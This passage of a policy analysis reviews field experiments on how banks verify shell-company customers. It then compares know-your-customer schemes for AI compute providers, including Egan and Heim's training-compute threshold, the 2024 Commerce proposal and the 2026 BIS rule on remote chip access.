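Each email also stated that the company had recently done more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million in business. If banks weigh risk against profit, they should have been more interested in companies that reported more than $30 million, or at least more willing to spend time checking them.

The researchers randomly assigned the combinations to banks within groups of similar banks. An earlier account of the project, Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry* (2020), explains that they first sorted banks by whether they had answered a preliminary email, whether they were in a rich country, a developing country or a tax haven, whether the address belonged to a head office or a branch, and whether the bank was one of the world's most important. This ensured, for example, that a Swiss head office that had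 answered the preliminary email was no more likely to hear from Pakistan than from New Zealand.

### How the researchers read the replies

Two coders put each email into one of four categories: no response, refusal, compliant or non-compliant. A bank counted as compliant if it was willing to open an account but required official photo identification for the beneficial owner. If a bank asked for a passport without specifying whose, the researchers wrote back to find out, and counted the bank as non-compliant if it still did not ask for the owner's.

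This test was lenient by the researchers' own reading of FATF's standard. They had at first also checked whether banks asked for certified copies, papers for the director and signatory, and proof of the company's existence, but perhaps one bank in a thousand asked for everything in the first round of emails. Even under the easier definition, 173 banks complied in that round and 328 did not.

About a third of the replies that asked for identification did not say it had to be the owner's. Some banks would apparently have accepted the passport of the research assistant who wrote the email. The trading company with nominee directors could easily pass that check. A bank that collects a passport without asking how its holder is connected to the company is following a procedure without finding out who owns the company.

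Before analysing the results, the researchers asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict them. The scholars expected banks to react strongly to risk, and forecast many more and much larger differences than the experiment found. The result therefore surprised academics, though it might have been less surprising to bankers and supervisors, whom the researchers did not survey.

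### Small effects, with exceptions

The published article's abstract, reproduced in Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Replication Data for* "Banking Bad?", describes banks as "moderately responsive to risk – though not reward" and the effects as small. In the journal's summary, *Banking bad?*, they write that banks "only marginally differentiated—if they differentiated at all" between high-risk and low-risk companies.

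The 2021 draft was blunter than the published article. It announced the "failure of the risk-based approach" and concluded that banks generally do not assess risk when deciding whether to open accounts for shell companies. The investigative journalists' network ICIJ spread this version in *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, which said the authors considered the risk-based regime broken. The published article's wording is the better guide, because banks did respond to risk, though disappointingly little.

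Banks reacted most clearly to the two strongest signals, a company from Pakistan and an owner who insisted on secrecy. In both cases, more banks refused and fewer offered an account, whether or not they required proper identification. More banks also failed to reply, although the evidence for this was weak in the secrecy case. The fall in compliant replies therefore does not mean that banks became careless with these customers, since a bank that has decided to refuse has no reason to ask for a passport.

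The Pakistani result may partly reflect the legal status of the two entities rather than worries about terrorism. One was a trust, a legal form that many banks distrust wherever it comes from. The other was a company whose emails disclosed that the Pakistani authorities had still not registered it after two years, and a bank might well refuse an account to a company that does not yet exist. The response to secrecy is therefore better evidence that some banks notice a warning sign and act on it.

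Banks replied less often to companies from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh than to the baseline companies, but the draft reports no other clear difference. Banks also replied less often to American companies, which may have more to do with the legal trouble a foreign bank can face under American law than with fear of money laundering.

Banks were less likely to ask for the owner's identification when a company was from a tax haven than when it was from Australia or New Zealand, which is the reverse of what FATF would want. The researchers considered whether banks were relying on checks already made in the tax havens, or were deliberately avoiding questions they did not want answered. They thought both unlikely and had no better explanation.

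Stated turnover made no significant difference to anything, even though the highest figure was sixty times the lowest.

### Three explanations

The researchers compared the results with three accounts of how banks behave.

A bank that weighs risk against reward, as banks do in Takáts's model of reporting, should be more wary of the Pakistani company than of the Australian one, and more eager for $30 million than for $500,000. The banks responded only weakly to risk and did not pursue the richer customers more eagerly. An expectation of getting away with serving criminals could explain the weak response to risk, but not the lack of interest in richer customers. This is good but not conclusive evidence that banks do not weigh risk against reward, because the clerk who answers a general mailbox may earn nothing from a large new account, even at a bank that pays its relationship managers well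 for one.

The second account, from behavioural economics, is that people depart from careful calculation in predictable ways, such as by reacting more to a vivid danger than to a more likely but less vivid one. That would fit a stronger response to terrorism than to corruption. The authors find this account consistent with some of their results, but say that in some cases it would predict larger effects than they observed.

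The researchers lean towards the third explanation, organisational routine. A large bank cannot let thousands of employees decide how to treat each applicant, so it gives them manuals, checklists and template replies. Many of the answers the researchers received were plainly templates. A bank can easily make a passport request part of a routine, but it is much harder to write instructions for deciding whether an unknown consultancy makes sense as a customer. Staff who follow the manual will therefore send much the same answer to everybody, regardless of risk or profit. If routine is the cause, telling banks again to use their judgement will achieve little unless the banks also change their manuals.

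The article is right to claim only "suggestive support" for this account, because the idea of routine can explain almost any result. A manual could instruct staff to refuse all companies from a list of countries, and a bank that followed it would respond strongly to risk without anybody exercising judgement. In 2020 the researchers themselves predicted that routines would make banks react to a company's country, and that large banks, which depend on routines most, would react more than small ones. By 2021 they gave routine as the reason banks did not react.

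If routine weakens the response to risk, incorporation firms should respond more than banks, since a firm with three employees has little need for written procedures. The January 2021 draft found that they responded even less. Two months later, the abstract of a talk, Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Banking Bad* (2021), described smaller intermediaries as more sensitive to risk than banks. Because the same project reported conflicting results, the comparison is weak evidence for or against the effect of routine.

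Legal endogeneity fits these results better than fear of supervisors does. A bank may have learned that inspectors accept a passport in the file as proof of compliance, whoever's passport it is. Fear of supervisors might also lead a bank to treat everybody alike, but the bank would then check everybody heavily. That is hard to reconcile with the first round, in which most of the banks willing to open an account did not ask for the owner's identification.

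### The banks that never answered

Only 22.7% of the emails to banks received a real reply. Most of the banks that didn't reply probably don't answer strangers at all, so the low rate isn't necessarily evidence that they were screening out dubious customers. Before the experiment, the researchers had sent every bank a harmless question about its services for international customers, and about three-quarters ignored it. When the researchers telephoned 95 of the banks that hadn't answered, they got through to fewer than a quarter.

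Findley and colleagues argue that banks that never reply are irrelevant, because a launderer can't get into the financial system through them. That is reasonable for measuring how easily a criminal can find an account somewhere. But leaving them out makes the results a poor guide to banks in general, since those that answer unsolicited emails from abroad may be unusually keen on foreign business or unusually relaxed about it.

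Banks that never answer strangers also make every effect look smaller. Suppose, with invented figures, that only 25 banks in 100 ever answer a stranger, and that a warning sign causes two of them to ignore the email. The effect is two percentage points across all 100 banks but eight among the 25 that could have reacted, so its apparent size depends partly on which banks are counted.

Some banks may also have had a policy that determined their answer before they considered the company's country. A few of those reached by telephone said that they could not open accounts for foreigners or had to meet the customer in person. In the experiment, every company was new to the bank, nearly always foreign, and made contact by email through an agent. A bank that already rated all such enquiries as high risk, in line with FATF's examples at the time, would have given the Australian and Bangladeshi companies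 the same answer. It would still have been assessing risk, though rather crudely. The experiment compared risky customers with riskier ones and included no low-risk customers, such as the pensioner who wants an account for her state pension.

### From a first reply to an open account

A reply to an enquiry comes at the start of customer due diligence. The employee who writes it may only be listing the documents needed for an application, which a compliance officer will later read, rate for risk and perhaps reject. Any enhanced due diligence would come after the last stage the researchers coded.

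Some evidence suggests that first answers are reliable. In an earlier trial, Sharman followed 45 incorporation firms to the last step before buying, and none changed its requirements, according to Allred and colleagues. But an incorporation firm wants to complete a sale quickly, and the person who answers the email may also do the checking, whereas banks usually separate the two jobs. Britain's 2011 review, which covered customers whom banks had already accepted, suggests that the later stages do not reliably make up for a careless start.

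The measure of compliance also could not show whether banks applied enhanced due diligence to the riskier companies, which is where a risk-based bank should differ most from one that follows a fixed list. It showed only whether banks met the basic duty to identify the beneficial owner of every company, whatever its risk, and many apparently did not. A perfectly compliant bank would have asked all twelve companies for their owner's identity and so shown no difference between them. The measure may also have been too strict for some banks, since FATF does not require a photo identity document.

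The experiment shows that banks reacted to serious warning signs mainly by turning the customer away. This is a blunt response to risk, because it treats an honest exporter from Bangladesh much as it treats a corrupt official. Nothing in the replies suggests that banks often offered such customers an option between acceptance and refusal at this stage, though some may have done so later.

The experiment also cannot show whether fixed rules would work better, because it had no group of banks under a rules-based regime. Banks with a fixed list would also have treated the twelve companies alike. The results do weaken the case for discretion, since a country gains little by granting it if banks barely use it to distinguish between customers. But a fixed list would be no improvement if banks ignored it, and many firms in the first experiment ignored a requirement as simple as asking for identification.

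The European Union's new regulation, which applies from July 2027, would allow a better test. Researchers could send the same enquiries to banks in the EU before and after that date, and to banks elsewhere for comparison. They would need to include some plainly low-risk customers and pursue the applications until the bank opened an account or refused.

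## Verifying the customers of AI computing providers

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Many developers rent chips and data-centre capacity from companies called compute providers. A provider knows who its customers are and how much computing they use, much as a bank knows its customers' payments, and it can cut them off. Since 2023 researchers and American officials have therefore proposed that providers check their customers roughly as banks do. These researchers and officials worry about models that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, and about foreign armed forces renting chips they are not allowed to buy.

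In the field experiments, banks' replies varied little with the risk of the companies that wrote to them, which is a discouraging precedent for computing providers. But providers can directly measure one possible sign of danger, the amount of computing a customer uses, because they bill customers for it.

### A threshold for the largest customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) was the most detailed early proposal for verifying the customers of AI computing providers. "Know your customer" is the banks' everyday name for customer due diligence. Janet Egan was then at the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They pointed out that American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips but not from renting them, and that American providers had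 no duty to verify who their customers were.

Their scheme would apply only above a threshold of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. They suggested starting at the level of the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold. Providers charge by the chip-hour, so they could work out how much compute a customer had used without looking at the customer's code or data.

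The conversion depends on how fast the chips are assumed to run. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train models in 2023, can perform at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that, an hour on one chip yields about 1.4 × 10^18 operations, and a run of 10^26 operations takes 70 million chip-hours. A provider that assumed full speed would calculate 28 million. The customer's bill also includes experiments and failed attempts, and Egan and Heim estimate that total use could be two to four times what the final training takes. A threshold in FLOP is therefore less exact than it looks, and the authority would have to prescribe the conversion for two providers to reach the same answer.

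Providers would keep a running total for each customer and set warnings, for example at 50% and 80% of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and a customer rents 20,000 H100s. At 40% of full speed, the customer would pass the warning levels after 73 and 117 days and the threshold after 146, so the provider would have about four weeks after the second warning to finish its checks. If it had not finished them, it would have to end the customer's access. Egan and Heim expect few close calls, because orders this large usually go through a sales team in advance and most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more.

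The checks come largely from banking. The provider would identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, verify the details against government registers, and ask in general terms what the computing was for. If the customer planned to rent the chips to others, the provider would check those users too. It would then watch for a mismatch between the stated purpose and the pattern of use. If a company said it would run a finished model but used its chips in a way typical of training, the provider would ask further questions.

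Providers would also report customers that matched high-risk profiles defined by the government. Egan and Heim's suggestions include companies on American sanctions and export-control lists, companies whose funding is unclear, companies with strong links to a "country of concern", and any customer requesting much more computing than the leading models need. A match would not by itself oblige the provider to refuse the customer. Egan and Heim would rely mainly on export law for refusals, and would amend it so that companies on the Entity List, the government's list of restricted foreign parties, needed a licence to get above-threshold computing.

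Egan and Heim also want the authority that supervises AI computing providers to coach them, but to impose penalties large enough to matter when a provider breaks the rules deliberately. Their argument for penalties comes from American banking, where regulators did not enforce reporting duties between 1972 and 1985 and few banks complied. Reports increased sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

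One part of their plan has since become harder to carry out. They hoped that the federal database of company owners would help providers identify who owns shell companies, but American companies no longer have to report to it.

### Every foreign customer, whatever the size

The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have required American cloud providers to identify every foreign customer, however little computing power the customer rented and however briefly. Customers would have been exempt from the checks only if they and all their beneficial owners were American.

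Like American banking rules, the proposal combined a fixed list of information to collect with a looser duty to verify identity. Before opening an account, a provider would have to obtain the foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. It would then use "risk-based procedures" to verify the customer's identity, through documents, other evidence or both, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. If verification failed, the provider would follow its own written procedures on whether to refuse the customer, close the account or allow restricted use under closer monitoring.

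Scale mattered only to a separate duty, under which providers would have to report foreign customers training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department would later publish the technical conditions that identified such models.

The department also planned to supervise by risk. It would collect a certificate from each provider every year and look more closely at providers whose services foreign hackers or model developers were more likely to use. A provider could apply for exemption from the identification duties if it ran an approved programme for detecting abuse. The exemption would have been somewhat like a safe harbour, but a weak one, because the department could revoke it at any time.

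The proposal was still not law in March 2025, when AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, collected its current copy of the text. By then President Trump had revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, the 2023 order on AI that called for the training reports. Trump had issued the other order, on verifying foreign cloud customers, at the end of his first term.

### From training compute to chip capacity

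The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, long held that renting out computing power was not an export, including in a 2009 opinion and again in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore use the same chip in another country.

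In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Among other things, it controlled exports of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This control used training compute as a measure of danger, but it did not require anyone to check cloud customers. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

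*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a measure from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November and is open for comment until 19 January 2027. A supplier now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS considers each licence application individually.

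Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the maximum number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* shows that the Diffusion Rule had already used TPP in an exception for small volumes, which let exporters ship chips totalling up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to a single recipient. That limit was more than twice the new threshold, but it counted chips delivered, while the new threshold counts computing power supplied to customers.

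Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres". These are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Launderers also divide their cash deposits to avoid a threshold, and Egan and Heim had predicted that AI developers would try the same thing.

BIS leaves some doubt about whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to several combined. For example, a data centre may have two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each, which exceed the threshold only when added together. The introduction to the rule sometimes refers to "an entity" and sometimes to "companies", and Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on how the total is calculated.

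The licence duty also depends on what the supplier knows. Suppose a supplier sells 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Norway whose main customer is a Singapore company with a Chinese parent. The supplier needs a licence if it knows about the parent and the planned use. Under American export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. The authorities can also infer knowledge if a supplier deliberately avoids looking at the facts, so it gains little by asking no questions. BIS expects "robust due diligence" into direct and indirect ownership, but a supplier cannot tell from that phrase when it has asked enough.

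The duty continues after the sale. If the Norwegian operator signs up the Singapore company a year later, the operator needs a licence itself. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold before 19 November have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. It reasons that they don't pose the same threat to national security. But the exemption depends on what the chips are used for, and some cloud services are designed so that the provider cannot see this. The provider may then have to rely on its customer's description.

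The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports.

Congress may go further. According to Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, the Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would write control of remote access into law, and the House of Representatives has already passed it. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) list RASA and another bill, MATCH, among the legislation they expect next.

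### What the threshold amounts to

An H100 has about 15,800 TPP (989 trillion operations a second times 16 bits), so 12,000,000 TPP equals about 760 H100s. That is fewer than the thousands of chips Egan and Heim mentioned.

The threshold can also be converted into training time. At 16 bits per operation, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second at full speed, whichever chips provide it, or 3 × 10^17 at 40%. The time needed for a training run is then

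10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 385 days,

and ten times as long, over ten years, for 10^26 operations. Training with 8-bit numbers, which the H100 handles twice as fast, would roughly halve both times. To reach 10^26 in 90 days with 16-bit numbers, a developer would need about 32,500 H100s, or 43 times the threshold.

The 2026 rule therefore covers much smaller customers than a training threshold of 10^26 would. The table compares three possible tests for four hypothetical customers. Each customer has its headquarters in China, uses a single data centre and runs its chips at 40% of full speed.

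| H100s rented | Operations performed | Over 12,000,000 TPP? | Over 10^25 operations? | Over 10^26 operations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for ten days | 3.4 × 10^22 | No | No | No |
| 1,000 for 30 days | 1.0 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| 700 for two years | 1.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes | No |
| 20,000 for 150 days | 1.03 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the two middle customers, a capacity test catches the one with 1,000 chips on the first day, even if it leaves after a month. The one with 700 chips never exceeds the capacity limit but eventually performs seventeen times as many operations as the other. This second case is rather artificial, since few developers would wait two years for a model that might be out of date when finished. For customers from the listed countries, the capacity test therefore catches nearly everyone a test of 10^26 operations would catch, and many others.

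The lower figure makes sense if the government also worries about how people use finished models. BIS says it wants to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models for hostile purposes. A customer that runs somebody else's model does no training, so a capacity threshold could cover it but a training threshold could not. Egan and Heim deliberately left this kind of use out of their scheme.

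Splitting work among providers affects capacity limits and training thresholds differently. If a customer rented 700 H100s from each of 40 unrelated providers, none would supply more than the capacity limit, although the 28,000 chips could together perform 10^26 operations in about 104 days. Developers prefer chips in one place with fast connections, so training a single model this way would be difficult. The customer would also have to connect the sites, and it is unclear whether 40 providers unaware of one another would then be operating linked data centres. A training threshold would also fail if each provider counted only its own chips. Egan and Heim want providers to share information about their customers, perhaps with a cryptographic method that reveals only the customers they have in common, but they warn that American antitrust law may restrict this.

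### Who sets the limit and who uses judgement

All three schemes contain both rules and standards, but they differ in where the provider has to use judgement and in who refuses a customer.

| Scheme | Whom the provider must check | What it must judge | Who decides on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's proposal | Customers above a training-compute threshold | Whether links to a country of concern are strong, and whether use fits the stated purpose | Mainly the government, through export rules |
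| The 2024 proposal | All foreign customers | How much evidence of identity is enough | Mainly the provider |
| The 2026 rule | Anyone who might bring the supply to companies from listed countries above 12,000,000 TPP | Who ultimately controls the customer, and when to stop asking | BIS, when it considers a licence |

The last column shows the most important difference from banking. A bank that suspects a customer usually has to decide for itself whether to refuse them. Under the 2026 rule, a provider whose customer has a Chinese parent company can put the case to BIS, which knows more about foreign armed forces than a data-centre operator does. A licence would then protect the provider better than most banking guidance protects a bank, as long as the provider kept to the terms. But the provider must first find out for itself that the customer has a Chinese parent.

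The 2024 proposal left more to providers and covered far more people. A student in Nairobi renting one chip for a course project would have had to pass an identity check, while an American company could have rented ten thousand without being checked. Egan and Heim's scheme would check the company but not the student. They also suggest combining the two approaches, with light checks for everyone and full due diligence above the threshold. This would resemble the distinction between simplified and enhanced due diligence, except that the level would depend on the size of the order rather than the provider's assessment of the customer.

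### Tick-box checks of owners

A threshold is hard to turn into a tick-box exercise because the provider either counts the chip-hours or it doesn't. The checks on customers above the threshold could more easily become one. Egan and Heim may be too hopeful in expecting information about owners to be easy to obtain because customers already have it ready for their banks. In the field experiments, many banks did not ask for the owner's identification. A provider could collect certificates and passports from a large customer, file them and learn nothing about who controls it.

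Suppose, for example, that the trading company with nominee directors is based in Norway, is owned equally by five people in China, and wants 2,000 H100s. Nobody owns 25%, so under the 2024 proposal or Egan and Heim's scheme the provider would find a beneficial owner only by asking who controls the company in practice. The 2026 rule requires due diligence into any direct or indirect Chinese ownership, so the provider should discover all five shareholders. But the licence duty depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, and this company has no headquarters or parent in China. The provider might conclude that it needs no licence, or might fear that an official would later find that someone in China had been running the company.

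Monitoring is the best protection against empty paperwork, and Egan and Heim's version is promising because it compares what customers said with what they do. But they admit that providers often cannot tell training from the running of a finished model. They hope that the type of chips, the connections between them and the hours of use will give enough clues, and they call for more research. Until providers can tell the two apart reliably, many will record a customer's stated purpose without being able to check it.

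### Inconsistent expectations

Inspectors should have less to argue about with the figure of 12,000,000 than with a word like "significant" on its own, but they may still disagree about what counts as "robust" due diligence. A licensing policy for chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, leaves similar room for disagreement. It requires the final recipient to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access.

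BIS must also apply a rule that others wrote. In its press release, BIS (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. FinCEN and the agencies that examine American banks divide the work in a similar way. It is too early to know whether BIS will interpret the text as its writers intended, and it has not yet published decisions showing how it treats similar providers.

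BIS may already have been inconsistent over time. Until November, a provider could cite BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 in support of renting chips to a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster says the new rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of some earlier arrangements of this kind. If BIS acted on those assertions, it would punish providers for conduct that its own guidance had seemed to permit. Other providers would then have good reason to distrust its guidance and avoid transactions close to the legal limits.

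### Defensive refusals

Within days of the rule's publication, suppliers seemed to be pulling back from Southeast Asia. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) cites a report that Nvidia told manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Nanos and colleagues add that the server makers Dell and SuperMicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. They also write that banks have put loans for related projects on hold.

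These reports do not prove defensive compliance. Shipments to these countries now need a licence unless the buyer has an American headquarters or parent, so a supplier without a licence is right to stop most of them. A supplier would be going beyond the law if it also refused exempt buyers or did not apply for licences it could probably get, but the reports do not show whether either happened. A bank that delays a loan may simply doubt that the borrower will receive its chips.

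Providers still have a clear incentive to over-comply, because they can be punished for missing a Chinese parent but not for turning away an honest company. The same imbalance encourages defensive checks at banks. Egan and Heim's profiles would strengthen this incentive. Egan and Heim suggest treating a director's current affiliation with a research institution in a country of concern as a possible sign of strong links to that country. A provider might drop a European start-up over one such director, though the profile calls only for a report.

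AI computing providers have a stronger commercial reason than retail banks to avoid refusing customers. A pensioner's account earns a bank very little, but a customer above Egan and Heim's threshold might spend tens of millions of dollars. A provider will hesitate to refuse such a customer and may even be tempted to accept a doubtful explanation, as relationship managers at British private banks did for their wealthiest customers. Defensive refusals therefore seem more likely among small foreign customers, whom the 2024 proposal would have covered but a high threshold would exempt.

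### Scale as a measure of risk

The reasons for using scale are mostly practical. A provider can calculate it from bills, without access to private data or guesses about motives. A customer can lie about its purpose, but it has to pay for the chips it trains on, so it can hide its scale only by dividing the work or hiding behind other customers. A high threshold also keeps the number of cases small enough for the authority to examine each one carefully. This fits Kaplow's analysis of rules and standards, since a simple rule sorts out the millions of ordinary customers and experts judge the few who remain.

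Scale measures only part of risk. FATF asks supervisors to consider threats, vulnerabilities and consequences. Training compute helps to estimate the consequences, because more of it has usually produced a more capable model, but it does not show whether the customer means harm. Most customers who could pay for 10^26 operations are likely to be well-known companies whose identity is not in doubt. For them, the main benefit of the scheme would be that the government learned what they were training, and Egan and Heim count this early warning as one of its chief purposes. The 2026 rule adds the customer's nationality as a measure of threat. This is easy to apply once ownership is known, but it treats every company from a listed country as suspect above the limit and misses dangerous customers from anywhere else.

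Egan and Heim acknowledge two further weaknesses. One is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the requirement halved every year, for example, a model that took 10^26 operations would take 1.25 × 10^25 three years later, and an unchanged threshold would miss it. The authority could lower the threshold, but the largest developers are using more computing every year, so a lower threshold would cover many more customers and lose part of its practical advantage. Egan and Heim want government and industry to review the threshold regularly. They would allow increases as well as cuts, because society may learn to cope with models that once seemed dangerous.

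The other weakness is that some harmful models are small. Egan and Heim mention specialised models that have already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons without needing massive amounts of computing. The customer in the table that rents 100 H100s for ten days would go unnoticed under every test, whether it was studying crop diseases or trying to make one more harmful. A threshold low enough to catch it would also catch many laboratories and small companies, and providers would again have to question customers to tell dangerous ones from harmless ones. Egan and Heim accept this gap and leave such models to other safeguards, including intelligence work.

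Checks based on scale also work only where someone measures computing use. A company that trains on its own chips has no provider to check it, and Egan and Heim suggest that large technology firms might have to keep similar records of their own use. The 2026 rule applies to data centres abroad, and Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from home. They also estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. They sell the data behind this estimate, and the trade figures they publish to support it also include ordinary servers. But if the estimate is roughly right, the rule on remote access does not cover a large amount of computing, because the users already have the chips.
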